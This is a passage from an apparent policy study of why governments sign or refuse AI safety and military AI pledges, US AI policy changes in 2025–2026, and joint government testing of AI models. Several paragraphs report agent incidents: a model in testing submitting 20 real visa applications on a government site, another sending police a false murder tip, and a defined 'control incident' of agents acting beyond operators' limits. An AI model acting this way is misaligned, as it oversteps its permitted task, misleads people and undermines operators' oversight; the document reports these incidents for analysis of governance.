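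Chatham House had argued that substantial cooperation on AI might come only after a crisis, once doing nothing had become more politically damaging than coordinating. The sequence of events in 2026 supports part of that argument. It also fits Grieco's formula, in which a larger shared danger makes an agreement more attractive even if the partners gain unequally. However, governments could not judge the size of the danger from the balance of power alone. They revised their estimates after hearing from AI companies and researchers, which is the kind of influence that domestic theories emphasise.

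Canada's position may have changed less than its signatures suggest. It needed Trump's agreement for the G7 statement in 2025 but not for the Call in 2026, so Carney could have held the same view both times and had more freedom to express it in September. His government continued its safety work in the meantime, including joint work with the British institute.

The Call also placed little burden on its signatories. None of the countries that Asianet Newsable names is home to a company at the forefront of AI development, so compulsory testing would fall mainly on American and Chinese firms. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, or France, the home of Mistral. This fits well with the structural view that states favour rules that bind others more than themselves. That view doesn't explain the timing, since Canada and Germany had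 no such companies in 2025 either.

Despite its earlier absence, France issued its own safety declaration on 9 November, when Macron held a remote meeting and released the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down, but the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. The interest that had turned France against binding rules in 2023 did not prevent a voluntary promise, which Mistral itself signed.

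Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, also joined Macron's meeting. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a tipping point. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency. He relied on advice from the AI Security Institute, which believes, though not with certainty, that AI may advance faster than people's ability to control it. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that he thought waiting for the summit would be too slow.

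Burnham's plan puts him at odds with Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The compact could test whether Britain follows Washington. If Trump refuses and Burnham signs with the other members, it will be the first time the two countries have made different choices on one of these texts. If Burnham weakens the compact until Trump accepts it, that will strengthen the case that Britain follows Washington.

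### What the cross-national data add

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) found that only six of its 40 states had signed all five of the international AI instruments it counted. A simple count gives an undemanding declaration the same weight as a demanding one. A state also may not have signed an instrument because it was not invited to, as could happen with the small group in Seoul.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined domestic rules instead. They define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier AI developer but has some influence over how people use AI. Their working paper covers 19 countries and the EU, with data up to 30 July 2026. They sorted provisions into four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, banning some uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents.

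Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required developers to evaluate their models. Two months later, governments that imposed no such duty at home could sign a call for mandatory testing. They may have been insincere, or they may have reasonably thought that a single middle power can't impose testing on a company based abroad. The second explanation is plausible because, as Schwab and colleagues stress, these states must govern models built by companies they can neither license nor tax.

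A third dataset, from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), measures preparation in 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, which the signatories of the Call wanted governments to share. The report leaves out military AI and says its sample should not be treated as a ranking. It also misses any preparations that governments have not made public.

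None of these datasets explains why states sign. A study of that question would have to compare signatories with non-signatories while controlling for their dependence on the United States, their governing parties, their AI industries and their leaders' view of the danger. The last of these would be especially hard to measure. Counts of AI incidents would be an unreliable substitute because they vary widely by source. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports more than 7,900 incidents for 2024, based on a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The AI Incident Database, which Schwab and colleagues cite, has 233 for the same year.

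## Why did the United States abandon some AI safety commitments and later adopt others?

When Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, the United States kept the same chief rival and much the same lead in computing power. If relative position drove American AI policy, most of that policy should have survived the change of president. Trump dropped some of Biden's safety measures on his first day, kept others, and three weeks later refused to sign the Paris declaration. From May 2026, his administration began adding safety measures of its own. A new president can't explain these additions, because Trump was already in office.

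Of the main measures since 2023, only Biden's order placed a clear legal duty on AI developers.

| Date | Measure | What it asks of developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Report very large training runs and share safety-test results | Binding until Trump revoked it |
| August 2024 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Let government testers examine models before and after release | None |
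| May 2026 | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | The same, with some testing in classified settings | Voluntary |
| August 2026 | Framework for testing hacking ability | Let the government assess what a model could do in a cyberattack | Voluntary |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Accept outside reviews, assess risks and keep internal checks | Apparently none |
| October 2026 | Demand for incident reports | Disclose incidents at once and repair the harm | Officials call it "not optional" but have named no penalty |

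### What Trump dropped and what he kept

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The order required developers to report training runs above an initial threshold of 10^26 computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. No known training run had reached that threshold when Biden signed the order.

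The rest of the government's testing was voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that neither company's agreement was legally binding. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level, which Jackson read as a dig at a safety bill with penalties that California's legislature had just passed. So even under Biden, developers could cite voluntary federal testing as an argument against binding state laws.

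Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Trump also ordered an AI Action Plan to secure the country's "global AI dominance". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

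The July 2025 Action Plan directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Party ideology explains these deletions better than competition with China. But the plan also assigned CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and called on agencies to prepare for AI incidents. Trump's officials had therefore accepted some of the arguments for testing a year before AI agents began making headlines.

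CAISI continued testing models and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. The three agreements CAISI signed that month built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The agreements also brought in testers from other agencies through a task force that the Biden administration had set up in November 2024.

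This continuity fits the prediction that agencies preserve their work across a change of government. But Lutnick could have closed CAISI and evidently found it useful, so the continuity doesn't show that CAISI prevailed over its superiors. Signed agreements also don't show how much testing CAISI could still do. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected CAISI's capacity and independence. By then CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

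Biden and Trump also both saw China as the main competitor. In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, which Abiri quotes, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards. Trump agreed about China but drew a different conclusion about safeguards. A theory based only on relative position cannot easily explain this difference, because the two presidents described the country's position in similar terms five days apart.

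### Was it DeepSeek?

DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office. This complicates the comparison, because a structural theorist could argue that any president would have loosened the rules after seeing R1.

The claim that R1 caused the revocation fails Collier's hoop test because the dates don't fit. The Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform, six months before R1. In the passage on AI, the party objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and didn't mention China. Trump revoked the order a week before R1 set off the fall in Nvidia's share price.

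The American lead had also been shrinking for some time. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% between January 2024 and February 2025. Biden was president for nearly all of that period. He did not drop safeguards in response, and his government signed its first testing agreements with developers halfway through. Perhaps his officials hadn't noticed how fast China was catching up, in which case their perception of the gap was what mattered.

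A structural theorist could still fairly reply that Biden's reporting duty applied only to American developers, so it could only slow the American side and would have become harder to defend as the race with China grew closer. A Democratic president might eventually have weakened it too. We can't observe what Kamala Harris would have done after R1, but nothing Biden did in 2024 suggests that his party was about to repeal the order.

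The change of government best explains why the United States abandoned Biden's policy, but DeepSeek's R1 probably had more effect on what replaced it. When companies commented on the Action Plan in March 2025, the industry already knew about DeepSeek, and OpenAI cited it as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. CAISI's new duties included assessing foreign adversaries' models. R1 may explain why the new policy paid so much attention to Chinese models.

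### The China race as an argument at home

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief rests on the assumptions that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that regulation badly slows innovation, and that the extra speed is worth more to national security than the safety lost. Abiri rejects all three and argues that the belief persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

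The companies used the argument in their submissions on the Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and objected to rules that differ from state to state. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Amazon said that open markets would best serve national security. Anthropic supported American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to using AI, but wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful system quickly.

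Technology companies were making this argument long before R1. Abiri recalls that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2023 an industry group told senators that too much regulation would give authoritarian nations an advantage. An industry that used the same argument against antitrust action in 2018 and against AI safety rules seven years later probably cares more about avoiding regulation than about the state of the race.

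Politicians also cited competition with China to argue against AI regulation. In 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "winning the AI race", saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without "European-style regulations". The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters defended on the same grounds. The argument failed in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

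It is harder to say how much the lobbying changed federal policy. The March submissions came too late to explain the January revocation. They may have influenced the Action Plan, and CAISI's later agreements resemble the voluntary partnership OpenAI had proposed. But public submissions show only what companies thought officials wanted to hear, and officials who already favoured light regulation needed little persuading.

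A self-serving argument can still be correct. Segal counts forty notable American AI models in 2024, fifteen Chinese and three European, and describes a Chinese state that directs private companies towards military goals. He warns that if Washington oversteps in its dealings with AI companies, it could slow innovation and make other countries distrust American technology. Abiri accepts that AI poses real security problems and argues only that deregulation won't solve them, since rivals catch up within months. The 2% gap in model performance supports this, but the American lead in chips was still much larger, and rivals can't copy chips as quickly as methods.

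The administration's decisions on chip exports are better evidence that commercial interests influenced policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Two of those buyers, Tencent and Alibaba, are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

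The government was therefore willing to sell China the main input China lacked, even while it rejected safety rules for fear of China. A structural theorist could reply that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Chinese chipmakers, and some officials may have believed this. The licences still match the domestic explanation's prediction that a leading state's export controls will contain exceptions that suit its own firms.

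### How safety measures returned in 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework to test whether advanced American models can be used for hacking. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by its early August deadline, and that the tests are meant to take place before a model reaches the public.

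The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Its signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Musk, Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. They accepted outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on how their models behave. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and presented it as the industry regulating itself. Five days later, he created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

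On 9 October, the task force's leaders made the strongest demand so far, that all AI companies "immediately disclose" incidents and repair any harm. They were responding to Anthropic, which had just told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce the demand. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

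The reporting plan was less of a mandate than it sounded. At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force gave one of its leaders, Emil Michael, the job of building a reporting system. But the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Within the next two days, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, one of which is to notify the government. On 17 October, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something the task force was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

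These practices do make it clearer what companies should report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine its operator's limits or oversight. An event counts even if it harms no outsider, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into acting. The agencies also want companies to report near-misses.

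*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) uses the visa case to explain the definition. Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. Nobody had hacked the model, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised, so an ordinary cybersecurity rule might not have covered the event.

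Trump had not gone back to Biden's policy. Biden's order required companies to tell the government about large models before anything went wrong, whereas the October demand concerns what they do afterwards. A late report can also have limited use. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder in July, and the company did not notice until late September.

### Four possible causes

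**Rogue agents.** Incidents involving rogue agents most clearly explain the October demand, which came on the day Anthropic contacted the task force. The task force's statement cited Anthropic's disclosure as the reason. Earlier incidents may also have contributed to the accord, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two months before. But they can't explain the first steps, because CAISI signed its new agreements in May and Trump ordered the testing framework on 2 June, before the public had heard about the break-in.

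Models' growing skill at breaking into computers fits these earlier dates better, and the June order addressed that danger. This skill also gives structural theorists their best argument about 2026, because a model that can break into networks is a potential weapon, and any government would want to know what its companies had built. Voluntary tests would let it find out without holding American firms back in their competition with China. However, Biden's reporting requirement would also have provided useful information with little burden on companies, and Trump revoked it. His officials may have come to see the danger differently between 2025 and 2026, but the documents that would show whether they did aren't public.

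By September 2026, several AI leaders were asking for more oversight. El Cronista reports that some asked Washington for federal regulation and that Trump ruled it out. If he had simply been following the industry, he would have gone further. The accord is closer to what OpenAI wanted in March 2025 than to what those leaders wanted 18 months later. Lobbying therefore helps explain why the new measures are voluntary, but does little to explain their timing.

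**Congress and voters.** LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported on 10 September that Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Sources close to the talks said that the senators' main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Cruz had dismissed European-style rules the year before, and there was no election or Chinese breakthrough in between. He seems to have changed his estimate of the danger, or of what voters thought about it.

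Trump signed the accord 19 days after that report, following a meeting that House Speaker Mike Johnson also attended. The voluntary accord might have been meant to prevent a binding law. The timing fits this explanation but is only weak evidence for it, because the summer's incidents would have pushed Trump and Congress in the same direction at about the same time.

A change of personnel may also have mattered. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and he was due to replace the venture capitalist David Sacks as Trump's chief adviser on AI. Clayton has cited financial regulators' work with banks on risk models as an example to learn from. He took over the task force only after the accord, so his background could explain the firmer tone in October but not the earlier measures.

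### After the November elections

Trump adopted his measures in the five months before the 3 November congressional elections. If he did so mainly to reassure voters, he would have had less reason to keep them afterwards.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. But the poll question combined AI with data centres, so voters angry about electricity bills could have agreed without having a view on rogue agents. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests but expects the election result to make strong AI laws more likely.

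The administration did not abandon its measures after the vote. Two days later, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate cases involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the department had set it up in a memo of 13 October, so the vote can't have prompted it. The memo also promised to support innovation "without burdensome regulation", which had been the administration's position since January 2025. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) says that the June order and the other executive measures remain in force unless someone repeals them. Their survival for a few weeks is weak evidence, because leaving a voluntary measure in place requires no effort.

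Congress has put more pressure on AI companies. Leading House Democrats asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the responsible committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, and that one Democrat is rewriting the proposed FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

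None of this can easily become law without Republican help. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of what they need to end a filibuster, and at least 259 in the House, about 30 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Mandatory safety rules still divide the parties, but rivalry with China has led them to agree on chip controls. Johnson and his Democratic counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, support adding tighter controls to the annual defence bill, even though Trump's administration has been licensing sales.

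The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February 2027, after the elections and with the new Congress in session. Fear of voters in November 2026 will look like a poor explanation for the October demand if Clayton recommends a legal duty to report incidents and Trump accepts it, and a better one if Trump lets the demand lapse without a law.

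## Why do states sign or refuse pledges on military AI?

Structural theory should explain states' decisions on military AI better than their decisions on other AI issues. A state that accepts a limit its enemy ignores may lose a war, so its government has more reason to consider its power relative to rivals than when it signs a statement about sustainable technology. If refusals of military pledges still follow elections and party beliefs, the structural explanation is weaker than it looks. But such refusals would be strong evidence against it only if the pledges restrict what armed forces can do, which they have hardly done so far.

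Governments have endorsed four main texts on military AI since 2023, none of them legally binding. Three came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States wrote the fourth, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

| Text | Endorsers | United States | China | What endorsers agreed |
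|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | Humans stay responsible, and states should write national policies and share lessons |
| Political Declaration, launched February 2023 | 32 on 1 November 2023, close to 60 by October 2024 | Yes | No | Armed forces should follow ten practices, including rigorous testing and senior review |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | Humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and AI needs safeguards |
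| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the close, 45 by July | No | No | States should review weapons legally, test them, keep audit trails and consider crisis hotlines |

News reports say about 60 countries endorsed each of the first two REAIM texts. The official list for the first, from the Government of the Netherlands (2023), has 57 names, including Palestine. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 61 for the Seoul text. The Japan Times reported 60, and counted 96 countries participating in the summit.

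Support fell at A Coruña, but by less than it first appeared. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the final day. Three weeks later the count had reached 40, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute. By July, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45 signatories. At least ten governments were therefore slow to sign rather than opposed.

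### What the signatories agreed to do

In most of the 25 paragraphs of the REAIM (2023) call, the signatories recognised a problem or invited someone to study it. They accepted two points that require no change in military practice: that adopting AI too late "may result in a military disadvantage", and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause accidental harm.

The Seoul text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), was firmer about nuclear weapons. Its signatories wanted human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use these weapons. They also stressed that work on responsible AI should not hamper military research.

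In A Coruña, negotiators dropped the nuclear clause and added practical steps. The REAIM (2026) text covers risk assessments before deployment, training for operators, records that investigators can check afterwards, and a national official responsible for military AI. Its measures for building trust between states are voluntary, and governments need to share information only when doing so is consistent with national security. Under the text, human involvement should be "appropriate" to the circumstances, which leaves each army to decide how much human involvement is enough.

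None of the three texts bans a weapon or provides for inspections. Some of the steps they call for would also make an army stronger, since commanders benefit from knowing whether their targeting software works.

The Political Declaration follows American practice closely. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) trace the declaration's paragraph on bias to the US Defense Department's own ethical principles. They cite the department's directive on autonomous weapons as an example of the senior review the declaration recommends. Steene helped develop the declaration, so he knows where its wording came from. The United States was asking other countries to do what it had already told its own forces to do, which is what structural theorists expect of a leading state.

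The United States announced the declaration on the last day of the Hague summit, with no public co-signatories. *What does global military AI governance need?* (Javadi and Onderco, 2024) says this surprised the summit's organisers, and sees the declaration as a tool for building a coalition outside the United Nations and influencing China. American diplomats had enlisted 45 countries by mid-November 2023 (Wang, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*) and 54 by March 2024 (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). In October 2024, a Pentagon official told a conference that close to 60 had joined (DefenseScoop, 2024).

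The United States dropped a clause on human control of nuclear weapons to get more states to sign a pledge on military AI. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp 2024) explains that many states without nuclear weapons thought that agreeing to regulate the weapons would make them seem legitimate. These states had no arsenals to protect, so they objected on principle rather than from fear of losing an advantage.

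RSIS argues instead that the A Coruña text lacks a nuclear clause because nuclear-armed states reject any conditions on how they use their arsenals. All of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI in nuclear command, which supports this explanation. But the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had accepted the clause in Seoul. Negotiators may have dropped it for either reason, or both.

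### The United States: two signatures and a refusal

Biden's government endorsed the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024, and in 2024 it voted for a UN resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted. Trump's government voted against a similar resolution in 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* noted, and two months later it did not endorse REAIM's A Coruña text.

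The 2025 resolution mainly arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voting against it, according to the United Nations record. Explaining its vote, the United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It may have had the same objection in A Coruña, where signatories took note of the resolution.

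Other American votes suggest a dislike of UN involvement rather than a wish to protect particular weapons. A week after A Coruña, only the United States and Paraguay voted against a UN panel of scientists to study AI's effects and risks (AP, 2026). The panel could not have taken any weapons or other capabilities away from the American armed forces. The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration that month, but it called only for voluntary cooperation.

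Objections to progressive language explain less here than they did in Paris. The A Coruña text mentions neither gender nor the environment.

China's progress is a weak explanation for the reversal because structural theory can predict opposite responses to it. The United States might have been able to sign safely in 2024 but needed more freedom of action once its lead had shrunk. Yet the theory also implies that a leader should accept equal limits more readily as its rival catches up, and Washington moved in the opposite direction. China's absence from the A Coruña text doesn't explain the refusal either, because the Biden administration had signed in Seoul without China.

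The change of government better explains the refusal, though Trump had already been in office for more than a year. Internal records might still show that military planners had objected too.

### China: one signature and two refusals

China had the same leader at all three summits, so a change of government can't explain its choices. It backed the 2023 call while recommending that states work through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. Javadi and Onderco think the organisers left the Political Declaration out of that call partly to keep China's support.

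The Seoul blueprint listed the Political Declaration among related initiatives and contained the nuclear clause. China sent a delegation to the ministers' meeting but declined to endorse the blueprint, as Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reported. Either addition might have deterred China.

Later events make the Seoul text's nuclear clause and its mention of the American declaration look less important as reasons for China's refusal. Two months after Seoul, Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons (RSIS, 2025). The Seoul clause went somewhat further, since it also covered actions that inform the decision, but China evidently accepted the central idea. China also refused the A Coruña text, which contains neither the nuclear clause nor any mention of the American declaration.

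In its account of A Coruña, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the Chinese foreign ministry called for weapons to remain under human control, for the UN to play its "due role", and for countries to stop seeking absolute military advantage. The newsletter also summarises a more candid article by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang. Jin argues that the declaration did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that developed military AI early, and that China, which is catching up quickly, needs to keep its freedom to develop and deploy the technology.

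Structural theorists expect a challenger to reason this way, but Jin doesn't speak for the government. The argument also fits the text poorly, because signing would have left China almost entirely free to catch up. Beijing's preference for the UN explains more. China did not vote against the 2025 UN resolution or abstain on it, even though the founders of REAIM had drafted it. Structural theory also predicts that a challenger will prefer the UN. If Bessent's account of Trump and Xi's Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 is right, both powers were still able to accept a similar principle in direct talks, nine months after A Coruña.

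### The Netherlands: a domestic start, then continuity

REAIM began in Dutch domestic politics. In 2021 the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the government to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the Hague summit was the result, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The government delivered a call to action, which was much milder than the treaty parliament had sought.

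The Netherlands may have supported a pledge on military AI partly because its defence ministry, which helped to organise the REAIM summit, wanted to use the technology. In the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), Kajsa Ollongren, then the defence minister, calls AI crucial to the armed forces of the future and praises the faster decisions it allows. Her ministry could support rules on responsible use without giving up anything it planned to buy.

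When a new Dutch coalition took office in July 2024, Ruben Brekelmans, from a different party, replaced Ollongren, but Dutch policy on REAIM stayed the same. South Korea also continued to sign after electing a president from the opposing party in 2025. Structural theory easily explains this continuity, because middle powers can't win an arms race against the United States or China and would gain from any rule that slowed it. But officials in both foreign ministries had also spent years building REAIM and had reason to protect it. South Korea's arms industry benefited too, since Korean companies showed their military AI products in the hotel lobby during the Seoul summit. Neither new government had much reason to stop signing, because they had so little to lose by it.

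### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

Brekelmans told Reuters in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. He said Russia and China were "moving very fast". Jin used the same comparison and added that nobody could easily check whether a rival was complying.

The comparison helps explain why there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, but it does not explain why states that should have felt the dilemma most strongly signed in A Coruña. Ukraine, which was at war with Russia, signed. So did Finland, which has a long border with Russia, and South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, as well as the Netherlands. They could all sign safely because a signature required no restraint. The dilemma was just as real in September 2024, when 61 states endorsed the Seoul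 text.

The wording had changed since then. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments felt uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Such policies may have discouraged governments that had no systems for testing or auditing military AI. They explain the American refusal less well, because American officials had written equally concrete practices into the Political Declaration.

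Several people at the summit said poor relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions European fears at the time that Washington might annex Greenland. Denmark, which had the most to fear from that, signed, as did 21 other EU members. The five missing from Spain's list are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, all of which had signed in 2023.

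Four of those five border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington. In structural terms, this would be fear of abandonment. But Finland and Norway signed even though they also border Russia, and Slovakia, which doesn't border it, did not sign. Some of the five may not have attended or not have finished their paperwork. If these states also stayed off the Seoul list, when Washington was in favour, fear of American displeasure can't be the reason.

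Britain signed the pledge in A Coruña although the United States refused. A year earlier, the same British government had joined the United States in rejecting the Paris declaration, so dependence on the United States did not decide British policy on every AI text. Ministers may have worried more about offending Trump at the time of the Paris declaration, when he had just taken office, or they may have cared more about the A Coruña pledge.

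Twenty-four of the 57 countries and territories that endorsed the 2023 call are missing from the 2026 list, and 12 others have joined. No published statistical study seems to have tested why states endorse these pledges. Such a study would need to separate states that refused from those that never attended, then compare their rivals, alliances, governing parties and plans for military AI.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), the quantitative work closest to this question, measured voters' support for six military uses of AI in nine countries, from analysing satellite images to suggesting attacks during combat. In one sample of 689 people, the average rating was 4.88 on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Voters with such mild views would put little pressure on a government to sign or refuse a pledge, though people can approve of a technology and still want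 rules for it.

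## Why do governments test AI models together, and why did Washington interrupt British access?

A state's choices about testing AI models with other governments are better evidence of its motives than its pledges on military AI. It can endorse every pledge without giving up any weapons, but joint testing requires it to share sensitive information.

Between April and October 2026, Britain's access to new American AI models changed, while the alliance between the two countries and the gap in power between them hardly did. In April, British testers examined a powerful new American model that almost no other foreign government could see. In September, an American developer did not give them its newest model, and the White House had reportedly asked for such models to be held back. In October, a British minister announced that the testers had access to the latest models.

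### How governments test a model

The developer supplies the model, usually under a voluntary agreement and often before release. The institute's staff give it questions and tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and try to get around its safeguards. They tell the developer what they found so it can fix problems, and they publish part of the results.

When two institutes test the same model, each can run the tests it is best at. The British and American institutes did this in late 2024 with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Their cooperation continued after the change of president. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* says that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported working with the two institutes to strengthen their safeguards.

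The institutes don't publish everything. Canada's institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) that testers should give readers enough information to understand and trust the results. It also recommends "selective disclosure". The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this as withholding test questions about weapons or hacking and details of how testers got past a model's safeguards. An attacker could use this material, and developers might train later models on published questions, which would make those models' scores meaningless.

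Governments test AI models together because few institutes have experts on every danger, and because developers would rather face one set of tests than several conflicting ones. Institutes also need common methods to compare their results. If one institute words its prompts badly, it may conclude that a model can't do something another institute has seen it do.

### The Network, from San Francisco to Seoul

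The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged the network to choose problems that members could solve better together than alone. The paper suggested that they agree on good practice for developers' safety frameworks, which are companies' plans for handling dangerous models.

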